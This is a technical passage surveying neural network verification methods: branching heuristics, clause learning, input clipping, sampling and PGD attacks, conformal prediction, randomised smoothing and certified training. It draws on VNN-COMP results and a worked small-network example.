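| $a$ | on | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $a$ | off | 0 | 0 |
| $b$ | on | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| $b$ | off | 0.75 | 0.5 |

If $b$ is off, $x$ is at most 0.5, and so is $a$. A verifier that derives this bound on $a$ proves the property in two cases. A verifier that still allows $a$ to reach 1 gets a bound of 0.75 in both cases and has to split each on $a$. This gives four cases, one of which is empty because $b$ cannot be on while $a$ is off. Including the root and the two failed cases, the verifier computes seven bounds instead of three.

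According to *Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025), existing verifiers usually compute the limits on hidden neurons once at the start and afterwards tighten only the bound on the output, because updating all the limits takes too long. In one network with three hidden layers, a full update takes about 10 seconds per subproblem.

The rule for choosing which neuron to split cannot make either verdict wrong, because the argument for correctness holds for any choice. A bad choice only makes the run slower. But every practical run has a time limit, so the rule partly determines which instances get an answer.

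### Scores and trial splits

The fastest rules score each neuron from numbers the verifier has already computed. VeriNet, a 2020 verifier by Henriksen and Lomuscio, splits the neuron with the greatest estimated effect on the output bounds, whereas comparable tools followed a fixed hierarchy. BaBSR, also from 2020, became the default in many verifiers. It uses each neuron's bounds and the biases of earlier layers to estimate how much a split would improve the output bound, without performing the split.

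Such estimates can be wrong, so filtered smart branching uses BaBSR scores to make a shortlist. It then tries splitting each neuron on the shortlist, computes quick bounds for both halves, and keeps the split with the best result. Each decision takes longer, but the tree is usually smaller.

*Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) extends the trials to two levels. The method splits on each candidate neuron, splits each half again on a neuron chosen by a simpler rule, and scores the resulting cases. A neuron that looks good after one split may turn out worse after two. The method runs these trials only near the top of the tree, where a bad decision affects the most subproblems, and uses the simpler rule below that.

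In the verifier Marabou, the score depends on how many other neurons become stable. If a split stabilises $m$ neurons in one half and $n$ in the other, the score is

$$\frac{mn}{m+n+1}.$$

The formula gives balanced splits higher scores because a split that makes one half easy and leaves the other as hard as before achieves little. A split with nine neurons in one half and one in the other scores 0.8, while a split with five in each scores 2.3.

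A trial split can also show that the verifier doesn't need to split some other neuron, because a neuron that is on in both halves must be on throughout the subproblem. Davis and colleagues use this inference in Marabou but not in α,β-CROWN, whose bounds can become looser after a split. They say the inference would be unsound there, but a looser bound is still valid, so it should only be less useful.

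The benefit of lookahead depended heavily on the verifier and the benchmark. With a 30-minute limit, adding lookahead to BaBSR in Marabou raised the number of solved instances from 1,192 to 1,228 out of 2,355. Nearly half of the gain came from NAP, a benchmark whose properties cover broad input regions defined by patterns of active neurons, where the number rose from 30 to 47 out of 235. The number of levels also mattered. Davis and colleagues used lookahead on the top five levels, and with four or six, Marabou solved only 36 NAP instances.

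α,β-CROWN already used filtered smart branching, and lookahead added only two solved instances, for a total of 619 out of 1,072. On the instances that needed branch and bound, the average speedup was between 15% and 24%, depending on the network. The extra trials pay off mainly on hard instances. In Marabou, one hard instance took 66 seconds instead of 538, but an easy one took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2.

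### Letting the false alarm choose the neuron

A failed bound also shows where the relaxation is inaccurate. Li and colleagues take the input $x^*$ at which the relaxed network violates the property most, and look for the neurons whose relaxation errors make this false alarm possible. Splitting a neuron with almost no error at $x^*$ would help little.

A neuron's score is the size of its effect on the output bound, multiplied by the gap at $x^*$ between the ReLU and the upper line of its triangle. If the bound uses the neuron's lower line instead, the score is zero. α-CROWN can already improve the lower line by adjusting its slope, but the upper line stays fixed until the verifier splits the neuron or tightens its limits.

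In the small network, the false alarm at $x = 0.5$ comes from the upper line for $a$, while $b$ contributes only through its lower line. The rule therefore picks $a$, which is the better first split.

Finding the exact $x^*$ would require solving a linear program for every subproblem. Li and colleagues instead use the corner of the input box where the linear bound they have already computed is worst. This shortcut fails on the small network because the only corners are −1 and 1, where the upper line for $a$ touches the ReLU and every score is zero. With many inputs, the worst corner for the output is rarely an extreme point for each neuron, so the scores are more informative.

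The table compares three rules in α,β-CROWN on four image classifiers. "Guided" is the paper's own rule, and "filtered" is filtered smart branching.

| Network | Mean branches, BaBSR | Mean branches, guided | Mean branches, filtered | Timeouts (BaBSR / guided / filtered) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 | 8 | 6 | 0% / 0% / 0% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 | 52,884 | 19,768 | 3% / 4% / 2% |
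| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 | 48,757 | 34,936 | 5% / 4% / 3% |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 | 996 | 651 | 1% / 1% / 1% |

On the Deep network, the guided rule needed about 200 times fewer branches than BaBSR, but it saved less than three seconds per instance and solved no additional instances. On the Wide network, it was at least as fast as BaBSR on 93% of instances, but its average was worse because a few hard instances produced very large trees. With about 100 instances per CIFAR-10 network, a one-percentage-point difference in timeouts is about one instance. Filtered smart branching had the smallest trees on all four networks, but its trials made it the slowest of the three on the Deep network.

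A bad splitting rule can slow verification far more than these comparisons suggest. Li and colleagues also tried a version that measured each neuron's effect with the gradient of the real network instead of the coefficients of the relaxation. On the Deep network, the average number of branches rose from 8 to 310,939, and the time rose from 7 seconds to 212. A neuron that is off at $x^*$ has a gradient of zero, so this version misses it even if its relaxation causes the false alarm.

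### Which subproblem to examine next

A verifier also has to decide which open subproblem to take from its list. Basic branch and bound takes them in the order in which they arrived. Zhang and colleagues instead start with the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. Their tool, Oliva, calculates for each open subproblem

$$\lambda\,\frac{\text{depth}}{K} + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{\hat p}{\hat p_{\min}},$$

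where depth is the number of splits so far and $K$ is the number of neurons. The number $\hat p$ is the lower bound on how far the output stays within the limit. It is negative for every open subproblem, and $\hat p_{\min}$ is the lowest value found. A strongly negative bound suggests a real violation, and more so deep in the tree, where less relaxation error remains. The experiments used $\lambda = 0.5$, which gives both terms equal weight.

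The order can help only if the property is false. To prove a true property, the verifier has to deal with every subproblem, and if its splitting rule depends only on the current subproblem, it builds the same tree in any order. In the experiments, Oliva was typically a few times faster than the basic order on instances with a counterexample and about equally fast on safe instances.

The order in which subproblems were explored made a large difference to how many problems were solved within a time limit. Zhang and colleagues tested 690 robustness problems, allowing 1,000 seconds for each. The basic order solved 276, and the greedy version of Oliva solved 539 with the same bounds and the same rule for choosing neurons. A second version of Oliva sometimes picks a less promising subproblem at random, especially early in the search. It solved 510, including 11 that the greedy version missed.

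The researchers chose radii at which the basic method could not decide without splitting, so the test leaves out easy problems. They also report that α,β-CROWN solved 307 instances and NeuralSAT solved 343. But they ran everything on an eight-core server and mention no graphics processor, which would put tools designed to use one at a disadvantage.

### Learning from cases that are already closed

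NeuralSAT saves work by recording why a case produced no counterexample. Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer took this idea from SAT solvers in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (2023). SAT solvers record a new rule, called a clause, whenever a combination of choices leads to a contradiction.

In the small network, $b$ cannot be on while $a$ is off. A verifier that discovers this can record the clause "$a$ is on or $b$ is off". If the two neurons belonged to a larger network and the verifier had already split ten others, up to 1,024 branches could contain the same impossible combination. The clause rules it out in all of them without computing another bound. A useful clause includes only the few splits that caused the contradiction, since a clause that lists every split on the path excludes only that path.

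Clauses can also fix whether a neuron is on or off without a split. In Duong and colleagues' example of a network with two hidden neurons, the first bound is inconclusive. NeuralSAT assumes that one neuron is off, proves that no counterexample exists in that case, and records a clause requiring the neuron to be on. The new limits then force the other neuron to be on, and this remaining case contains no counterexample either.

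NeuralSAT sometimes restarts its search from the root but keeps the clauses it has learned, so a poor choice of early splits hurts the search less. Duong and colleagues report that clause learning and restarts together helped it verify 53% more problems on one hard benchmark.

### Cutting away parts of the region

Clip-and-Verify uses the linear bounds to shrink the input box. On the small network, one valid bound is $y \le 0.5x + 0.5$, which is below 0.6 for every $x$ below 0.2. This proves property A there, so only the interval from 0.2 to 1 remains. On that interval $a$ is always on, and the next upper bound on $y$ is 0.5, which proves the property without splitting.

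The tightest bound is not always the most useful for this purpose. The constant bound of 0.75 removes nothing because it is above 0.6 everywhere.

Splits also let the verifier clip the box. If $b$ is off, then $x \le 0.5$, so the box shrinks to the interval from −1 to 0.5. The verifier can then use the stored formula for the input of $a$ to lower its upper limit from 1 to 0.5, without repeating the full calculation of the limits. With clipping, splitting $b$ first takes only two cases, as in the last column of the table for the small network.

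With several inputs, a condition has the form $c_1x_1 + \dots + c_nx_n + d \le 0$. For an input with a positive coefficient $c_i$, the new upper limit is

$$x_i \le \frac{-d - \sum_{j \ne i} \min(c_j x_j)}{c_i},$$

where each minimum is taken over the current box. For example, if $x_1$ and $x_2$ lie between 0 and 1 and $x_1 + 2x_2 \le 0.8$, then $x_1$ is at most 0.8 and $x_2$ at most 0.4. The new box still contains some points that break the condition, but it has only 32% of the original area. If even the lowest value of the left-hand side over the box is above zero, no input meets the condition and the verifier can discard the subproblem.

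In the network where a full update took 10 seconds, Zhou and colleagues recalculated the limits from a clipped box in 0.3 seconds. They also developed a more precise version that keeps the exact condition instead of a box. For a single condition, it only has to find the best value of one multiplier, which it can do by sorting $n$ numbers. This took 0.0028 seconds per round in their tests, while a commercial linear-program solver took 2.47 seconds even when stopped after ten steps.

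Clipping reduced the number of subproblems by up to 96% on some instances. According to Kaulen and colleagues, the α,β-CROWN team told the VNN-COMP organisers that clipping also more than halved the total running time in one application, verifying functions that prove a control system stable.

Clauses and clipping remove cases from the search, so they need more care than a splitting rule. A wrong clause or an incorrect limit could discard a real counterexample and lead to a false "safe", whereas a poor score for a neuron only wastes time. Both methods are sound because they remove only inputs that cannot occur in the subproblem or for which a valid bound has already proved the property.

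### Stopping before the question is settled

A verifier can also stop on purpose when its bounds are close enough. This gives up some answers, however good the splitting rule is. Li, Kazi and colleagues (2026), in *E-Globe*, treat verification as a search for the smallest margin $f^*$, the least distance by which the output stays within the limit anywhere in the region. A negative margin means that a counterexample exists. E-Globe keeps a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on $f^*$, and stops once

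$$u - l \le \epsilon$$

for a tolerance $\epsilon$ that the user chooses. The result is called an $\epsilon$-global optimum because it locates the true minimum to within $\epsilon$.

If $l$ is positive, the property holds, and if $u$ is negative, E-Globe has found a counterexample. If zero lies between $l$ and $u$, the verdict is "unknown", but the user learns that the margin is within $\epsilon$ of zero. This is more informative than an ordinary timeout, which may give no indication of how close the network is to a violation.

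For property A on the small network, the margin is $0.6 - y$. The first linear bound, $y \le 0.75$, gives $l = -0.15$, and running the network on $x = 0.5$ gives $u = 0.1$. With a tolerance of 0.3, the search stops here without an answer, although the property is true. With a tolerance of 0.2, it continues, and splitting on $a$ raises the lower bound to 0.1, which proves the property.

E-Globe gets its lower bounds from β-CROWN. For the upper bounds, it writes each ReLU input as $p - q$ and its output as $p$, where both numbers are nonnegative and at least one is zero. This describes the ReLU exactly, so any solution corresponds to a real input. The solver may find only a local minimum, but the value is still a valid upper bound. The solution also shows which neurons are on and off near a likely worst case, and E-Globe prioritizes splits that match this pattern.

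The overall lower bound must be the smallest of the open subproblems' lower bounds, since the worst input could be in any of them. The pseudocode in the paper instead takes the larger of the two new bounds. A verifier that followed it literally would declare the false property B ("$y$ is below 0.4") safe after a split on $a$, because the margin is at least 0.4 when $a$ is off, even though it falls to −0.1 when $a$ is on. According to the appendix, the update uses all remaining subproblems, so the line is probably a misprint.

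Li, Kazi and colleagues classify E-Globe as incomplete but say that it handles nearly all instances in practice. The evidence for the full search is thin because they tested it on only one CIFAR-10 instance, with a network of two hidden layers of 256 neurons each. An exact solver needed more than 2,000 seconds for that instance. Across tolerances from 0.01 to 1, they report that E-Globe was two to three orders of magnitude faster, with the largest speedups at the loosest tolerances. On the same instance, the preference for matching splits raised the lower bound faster than filtered smart branching did, most clearly after about 200 rounds.

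## Sampling and attacks in place of exhaustive search

Running a network on one input takes far less time than proving a property for all inputs, so many verifiers begin by testing some inputs. A single violation disproves the property. Finding none doesn't prove the network safe, but some tools report "safe" anyway. Others draw inputs at random and prove the weaker claim that the network fails on only a small share of inputs.

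### Attacking first and proving later

A common first stage is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts at a random point in the region and moves step by step towards a violation. Let $m(x)$ be the margin by which the output meets the property, such as $f_c(x) - f_j(x)$ for local robustness. In a box-shaped region, each step is

$$x_{k+1} = \Pi\big(x_k - \eta\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla m(x_k))\big).$$

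The gradient $\nabla m$ shows whether raising each input would raise or lower the margin, and every input moves by $\eta$ in the direction that lowers the margin. The projection $\Pi$ then moves any input that has left the box back to the nearest limit. FGSM, one of the attacks in DLV's experiments, takes a single large step of this kind. PGD takes many small ones and usually restarts from several random points.

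For property B on the small network ("$y$ is below 0.4"), the margin is $0.4 - y$. From $x = 0.05$ with steps of 0.1, PGD reaches $x = 0.45$ after four steps, where $y = 0.45$ violates the property. From $x = -0.5$ it never moves, because the graph is flat there. Half the starting points have this problem, so in about one of every thousand sets of ten random starts, all ten fail.

Gradients help most when there are many inputs. Suppose a classifier takes the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, and the top class leads by 1. Changing one number within the allowed region can raise or lower the lead by up to $2/3072$, and the effects add up. PGD uses the gradient to move every number in the direction that lowers the lead, so the lead falls by 2 and the class changes. In a random image from the same region, the effects mostly cancel, and the lead typically moves by about 0.02. By Hoeffding's inequality,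 a standard bound on sums of random numbers, fewer than one in $10^{166}$ images in the region have the wrong class, so random sampling has almost no chance of finding one.

Two related tools at VNN-COMP 2026 show a similar pattern. NNV starts by running the network on a fixed number of samples, while its Python successor, n2v, uses PGD. The table gives the number of counterexamples Ladner and colleagues credited to each.

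| Benchmark | Inputs | NNV | n2v | Most found by any tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 47 | 38 | 47 |
| safeNLP | 30 | 645 | 644 | 662 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 12 | 32 | 33 |
| TinyImageNet | 9,408 | 10 | 35 | 39 |

With five inputs, NNV found more counterexamples than n2v, but with thousands of inputs it missed most of them. The comparison is rough because the tools differ in other ways, and NNV can also construct counterexamples during its exact analysis.

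An attack stage cannot make a "safe" verdict wrong as long as a sound proof follows it, and a failed attack only adds to the running time. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool in the same competition, runs PGD, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN bounds, and never splits the problem. It found 1,007 counterexamples, 85% as many as the winner, α,β-CROWN, but proved only 544 properties, compared with α,β-CROWN's 1,982. Most of the difficulty in verification is in proving that properties hold, which attacks cannot do.

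When a strong attack fails to find a counterexample, that is good evidence of safety but not proof. Kaulen and colleagues describe the ml4acopf benchmark, whose networks predict how to run a power grid. Its designers adjusted the instances until a simple PGD attack no longer found counterexamples easily, but α,β-CROWN still found them in five of the 69 instances in VNN-COMP 2025. For a benchmark of small vision transformers, the designers removed nearly every image on which PGD succeeded within 1,000 restarts of 100 steps each. No tool has found a counterexample in the 200 remaining instances, but α,β-CROWN proved only 125 of them in 2025.

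### Reporting "safe" after a failed search

SobolBox, a tool by Sarthak Das, treats such evidence as enough for a verdict. It runs the network as a black box, without looking at the weights. The 2025 version worked in three stages:

1. It ran the network on points from a Sobol sequence, which fills a box more evenly than random points do.
2. It took the points with the lowest and highest outputs and improved them with L-BFGS-B, a standard method of local optimisation that keeps every input within its limits.
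3. It used the solver Z3 to check whether the resulting range of outputs contained a violation. If not, it reported "safe".

On the interval from −1 to 1, a plain Sobol sequence starts with −1, 0 and 0.5. The third point happens to be where the small network's output peaks, so the search refutes property B there. With only the first two points, it could easily make the same mistake as a coarse grid.

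The range in the third stage comes from outputs the network produced, so it can be too narrow but never too wide. Relaxations make the opposite error, which is why their "safe" verdicts are sound. Das describes the tool's "safe" verdicts as "high-confidence but unsound".

At VNN-COMP 2025, the organisers counted SobolBox's incorrect results in two ways. In the first count, they accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no tolerance when they ran it. In the second, they allowed a tolerance of $10^{-6}$ for rounding.

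| Benchmark | Incorrect, zero tolerance | Incorrect, small tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| safeNLP | 21 | 403 |
| SAT ReLU | 33 | 33 |
| ACAS Xu | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 55 | 437 |

Both counts also include "unsafe" verdicts given without a valid counterexample, so they overstate the number of false "safe" verdicts. Most of the 33 errors on SAT ReLU may be such "unsafe" verdicts, since SobolBox earned no credit for a "safe" verdict on that benchmark.

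The errors on safeNLP are more telling because its networks are tiny, with just 30 inputs and a single hidden layer of 128 neurons. The tolerance changed 382 of SobolBox's 795 high-confidence "safe" verdicts from correct to incorrect. The strict count also supports the larger figure, because it includes 647 counterexamples found by α,β-CROWN among the 1,080 instances. At most 433 instances can then be safe, so at least 362 of the 795 verdicts, nearly half, were wrong.

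The competition penalizes incorrect results, but reporting "safe" without proof still gains points on average if it is right more than 15 times in 16. SobolBox did well on some benchmarks, and gave the correct verdict on all 60 instances of LinearizeNN, whose networks have four inputs.

In 2026, SobolBox had only two incorrect results, down from 437. The new version adds particle swarm optimisation, in which many candidate inputs move through the region and share the best positions found, and a further search for violations near each optimum. But it earned credit for far fewer "safe" verdicts, 204 compared with 1,122 under the strict count of 2025, and had none on safeNLP. For networks with binary inputs and outputs, it now has a separate search mode that never reports "safe". Both of its errors were on cGAN, a benchmark of image generators, where it found ten counterexamples and α,β-CROWN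 found twelve. The drop in errors therefore seems to come more from reporting "safe" less often than from missing fewer violations.

### What a run of clean samples proves

Random samples can support a precise claim if the claim is about probability. Suppose inputs come from some distribution, and the network violates the property on a share $p$ of them. The chance that $n$ independent samples all miss the violations is $(1-p)^n$. If we want to be wrong with probability at most $\delta$, then after $n$ clean samples we can conclude that

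$$p \;\le\; 1 - \delta^{1/n} \;\le\; \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

The bound is a confidence statement. If the true share were larger than the bound, the probability of drawing $n$ clean samples would be below $\delta$. This does not mean that the network is safe with probability $1-\delta$, and the bound applies only to the distribution that produced the samples.

On the small network, property B fails for $x$ from 0.4 to 0.6, which is 10% of the interval from −1 to 1. The chance that 44 uniform samples all miss this part is $0.9^{44}$, or 0.97%. So if none of 44 samples violated the property, we could say with 99% confidence that fewer than 10% of inputs violate it.

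If property B is changed to "$y$ is below 0.499999999", only inputs within $10^{-9}$ of the peak violate it, or one in a billion. The property is still false, but 44 samples have only about a one in 23 million chance of revealing this. The samples justify the same claim as before, and the claim is still true, but it is not much use for deciding whether the property holds. Ruling out rarer failures requires proportionally more samples.

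| Failure rate ruled out with 99% confidence | Clean samples needed | Time at 1,000 samples per second |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44 | under a second |
| 1% | 459 | under a second |
| one in a million | 4.6 million | 77 minutes |
| one in a billion | 4.6 billion | 53 days |

Unlike the size of a grid, the number of random samples needed does not depend on how many inputs the network has. If 459 random images produce no failures, we can rule out a failure rate of 1% or more with 99% confidence, for a network of any size.

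PGD does much better than sampling on the one-in-a-billion property. Once it is within one step of the peak, it can halve the step size each time, and after 27 halvings from 0.1 it is close enough to find the violation. This works because the graph slopes up towards the violation. If the violation were a narrow spike on a flat stretch, PGD would have no slope to follow towards it. To test verifiers, researchers have trained networks with counterexamples that attacks tend to miss.

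### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction extends this reasoning from yes-or-no outcomes to numbers. The tool draws $m$ random inputs, computes a score for each (for instance the output $y$), sorts the scores and uses the $\ell$-th smallest, $R_\ell$, as a limit. Hashemi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space*, state the guarantee in two levels:

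$$\Pr\big[\,\Pr[R_{\text{new}} \le R_\ell] > 1-\epsilon\,\big] \;>\; 1 - \mathrm{betacdf}_{1-\epsilon}(\ell,\; m+1-\ell).$$

The inner probability is over a new input from the same distribution, and the outer one is over the random draw of the $m$ samples. The last term, the cumulative distribution function of the beta distribution, equals the probability of at least $\ell$ successes in $m$ independent trials that each succeed with probability $1-\epsilon$. If $\ell = m$, this is $(1-\epsilon)^m$, so the bound for clean samples is a special case.

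A simpler version of the guarantee sets $\ell$ to $(m+1)(1-\epsilon)$, rounded up, and gives an average coverage of $1-\epsilon$ over all possible sets of samples. But with 999 samples and $\epsilon = 0.2$, the true coverage falls below 80% for about half of those sets. Choosing $\ell = 830$ instead of 800 raises the confidence in 80% coverage to more than 99%.

On the small network, the 830th smallest of 999 uniformly sampled outputs is typically about 0.33, which is below 0.4. The tool can then report, with more than 99% confidence, that at least 80% of inputs meet property B. That report is correct, since 90% of inputs do, but property B is still false because the other 10% violate it.

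Hashemi and colleagues apply the method to segmentation networks, which assign a class such as "road" or "pedestrian" to every pixel of an image. A separate guarantee for each pixel is of little use because the error probabilities add up. With 10,000 pixels and an error probability of 0.01% for each, the sum reaches 100%, which leaves no joint guarantee. The method therefore bounds all outputs together.

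The simplest such bound is a box, which is very loose when there are many outputs. An earlier method trained a small ReLU network to imitate the large one, computed the small network's output range with NNV, and widened this range by a conformal bound on the difference between the two networks. NNV ran out of time or memory when the changes covered whole images. The 2025 method needs no second network. It draws a convex shape around a sample of the original network's outputs, adds a "clipping block" that keeps outputs within this shape, and widens the shape by a conformal bound on the difference between the original and clipped outputs. Hashemi and colleagues tested it on large segmentation models for street scenes and medical images, which they believe existing deterministic methods cannot handle.

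*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version of NNV, which includes conformal prediction for networks with too many unstable neurons for exact analysis. The computation required grows with the time it takes to run the network, whatever its architecture. n2v offers the same kind of verification.

VNN-COMP accepts only "safe", "unsafe" and "unknown" as answers, so a tool cannot report a probabilistic guarantee. In 2025, NNV reported "safe" on 190 of 200 CIFAR-100 instances, on networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and 19 of those verdicts were incorrect under the small tolerance. α,β-CROWN proved 100 instances safe and found counterexamples for 29. NNV's verdicts probably came from conformal prediction, because it reported no "safe" verdicts on the similar TinyImageNet benchmark that year. This is not certain, since the published results list verdicts by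 tool and not by method. In 2026, NNV reported "safe" on 93 CIFAR-100 instances, with no errors.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, which Hashemi and colleagues trace to work on classifiers by Cohen and colleagues in 2019, gives a guarantee for every input within a radius. But the guarantee is for a different classifier. Given a network $f$, the smoothed classifier $g$ adds random noise to an input many times, runs $f$ on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. The noise is Gaussian, with standard deviation $\sigma$ for each input. If $f$ returns class $c$ on more than half of all noisy copies of $x$, with probability at least $p_c$, then $g$ returns $c$ for every input whose Euclidean distance from $x$ is less than

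$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_c),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

The formula comes from the worst case, in which $f$ returns $c$ on one side of a plane and another class on the other. If $x$ is on the $c$ side at distance $d$ from the plane, a noisy copy stays on that side with probability $p_c = \Phi(d/\sigma)$. Moving $x$ towards the plane lowers this probability, which reaches one half when $x$ has moved the full distance $d = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_c)$. By the theorem, no other network with the same $p_c$ can lose its majority after a smaller move.

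Nobody can calculate $p_c$ exactly for a large network, so the tool estimates a lower limit from samples, and the guarantee has a small probability of being wrong. If $\sigma = 0.25$ and the network assigns class $c$ to all of 1,000 noisy copies, then $p_c$ is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, which gives a radius of 0.62. With 100,000 copies, all assigned class $c$, the radius grows only to 0.95.

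The small network shows that a guarantee about a smoothed classifier can reveal little about the original network. Suppose the two classes are "meets property B" and "violates property B", again with $\sigma = 0.25$. Even at $x = 0.5$, the noise moves the input out of the violating interval 69% of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore returns "meets property B" everywhere, although the original network violates it on a tenth of the region. The guarantee is useful only if the finished system uses $g$, which requires running the network many times for each answer.

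### Whether a probabilistic guarantee is enough

The first argument against relying on probability is that an attacker does not draw inputs at random. In the example with 3,072 inputs, any feasible number of random samples would find no failures, and the resulting bound on the failure rate would be true, yet PGD finds a failure immediately. A sampled guarantee covers only the chosen distribution, while a sound "safe" verdict covers every distribution over the region, including one that puts all its weight on the worst input.

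In their work on segmentation, Hashemi and colleagues define a pixel as robust if its label stays the same under every permitted change, and they cite adversarial attacks as motivation. But their method establishes that the outputs stay within certain limits for most inputs from a chosen distribution, so a pixel it labels robust can still have a counterexample.

Rare failures also matter without an attacker. If 1,000 cars each classify ten images per second and the network fails on one image in a million, the fleet would average one failure every 100 seconds. A failure rate estimated from samples applies to the fleet only if real images resemble those samples, and uniform noise in a box around a test image does not resemble the effects of a dirty lens or low sun.

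The argument for sampling is that formal verification often gives no answer. Ladner and colleagues describe six image classifiers trained to make proofs easier. α,β-CROWN still timed out on 2,994 of 60,000 robustness properties after 1,000 seconds each, including 14% of those for one network. The user may learn nothing from a timeout, while a few thousand samples at least bound the failure rate. Many hazards, such as sensor noise, also involve no intelligent opponent, and for these a failure rate under a realistic distribution may be more informative than an exact proof about a tiny box of inputs.

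How often exact methods fail depends heavily on the property, so a network's size alone is a weak reason to use sampling instead. At VNN-COMP 2026, α,β-CROWN returned "safe" on all 18 instances for VGG16, the largest network in DLV's experiments. Some of the benchmark's properties let only a single pixel change.

A bound on the failure rate, obtained by sampling, is enough when the inputs come from a physical process that engineers can measure and the system can tolerate occasional failures, but not when an attacker can choose the inputs or a single failure would be a disaster. In either case, the result needs to be labeled with the input distribution, the failure rate and the confidence, because a user who reads only "safe" cannot tell it from a proof.

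## Making the network or the property easier to verify

Engineers can also reduce the work by changing what they verify. They can train a network to have tight bounds, replace it with a smaller network, or pick a property that is easier to prove. The resulting proof can be sound, but it may apply to a less accurate network, a network that nobody uses, or a weaker claim than the user wanted.

### Training with bounds in the loss

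Two networks can compute the same function and still have very different interval bounds. For every $x$ from −1 to 1, the small network's output $a - 2b$ equals

$$y = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(0.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x - 0.5) - \mathrm{ReLU}(0.5 - x)\big).$$

For the original version, interval bounds show only that $y$ is at most 1. In the new version, the two inner ReLUs are never negative, so the outer one receives at most 0.5. Interval bounds now give the true maximum and prove property A ("$y$ is below 0.6") without splitting, although the network has one more neuron.

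*Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) describes theoretical results that extend this idea to functions in general, but the networks they construct are likely to be exponentially large. Certified training instead looks for suitable weights in a network of ordinary size. As *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) sets out, the interval bounds on a layer's weighted sums have the centre and half-widths

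$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r,$$

where $\mu$ and $r$ are the centre and half-widths of the bounds on the layer's inputs, and $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. Because the bounds are simple functions of the weights, gradient descent can tighten them during training.

Training normally lowers a loss $\mathcal{L}$, a number that is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. For robustness, what matters is the highest loss anywhere in the region around a training image. This number takes too long to compute, but it lies between two that do not:

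$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}} \;\le\; \max_{x' \text{ in the region}} \mathcal{L}(x') \;\le\; \mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}.$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss at the worst input that a PGD attack finds, and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ is the loss computed from guaranteed lower bounds on the correct class's margin over the other classes.

Training on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}$ alone produces networks that resist attacks but are hard to verify. Training on $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ alone makes proofs easier but costs accuracy, partly because it penalises violations that exist only in the relaxation. MTL-IBP, one of the best current methods, minimises a mixture:

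$$\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}} + (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}.$$

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) compares it with three other methods. The original interval bound propagation (IBP) method combines $\mathcal{L}_{\text{ver}}$ with the ordinary loss and gradually enlarges the region during training. CROWN-IBP adds a backward pass to tighten the final bound. SABR first runs PGD, then computes interval bounds for a small box around the input PGD found.

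The losses in SABR and MTL-IBP can be lower than the true worst case, but this can't make a "safe" verdict wrong, because the loss only guides training and a sound verifier checks the finished network. Surprisingly, all these methods give the best results even though they rely on interval bounds, which are usually much looser than the alternatives.

### What certified training costs in accuracy

The table shows the results that Ladner and colleagues report for six networks that Konstantin Kaulen trained with MTL-IBP for VNN-COMP 2026. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a network classifies correctly and for which α,β-CROWN proved local robustness within 1,000 seconds. A radius of 2/255 lets each pixel value change by up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255.

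| Images | Radius | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

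Networks with ordinary training can classify well over 90% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Those with certified training at the larger radius classify only 57% correctly, and the proofs cover about a third of the test images. Few applications could accept that loss of accuracy in return for robustness to changes of eight grey levels.

The wide network for the smaller radius seems less robust than the standard one, but this may only be due to the time limit. If every timeout were safe, its certified accuracy would be 74.6%, compared with 72.6% for the standard network.

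Progress in certified training has been uneven. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos tried 300 training configurations for each method on each benchmark and compared the best trade-offs between ordinary and certified accuracy. At a radius of 8/255, the original IBP method was still among the best when well tuned, and certified training had improved only marginally since IBP was introduced. At smaller radii, SABR generally gave the highest ordinary accuracy and MTL-IBP the highest certified accuracy. On TinyImageNet, better tuning alone improved MTL-IBP's published results by about two percentage points on both measures.

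Published results may also be too optimistic, because researchers commonly tune their methods on the same test images used for the final score. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images, every method's trade-offs got worse. They conclude that earlier evaluations substantially overestimated how well these methods perform on new data.

### Networks with a built-in limit on change

Some networks need no separate verifier because their layers limit how fast the output can change. Suppose that the list of class scores has a Lipschitz constant of 1 in Euclidean distance. Moving the input by $d$ can then reduce the top class's lead by at most $\sqrt{2}\,d$, which happens when its score falls by $d/\sqrt{2}$ and a rival's rises by the same amount. If the lead at $x$ is $m(x)$, the label is therefore safe within a radius of

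$$R = \frac{m(x)}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

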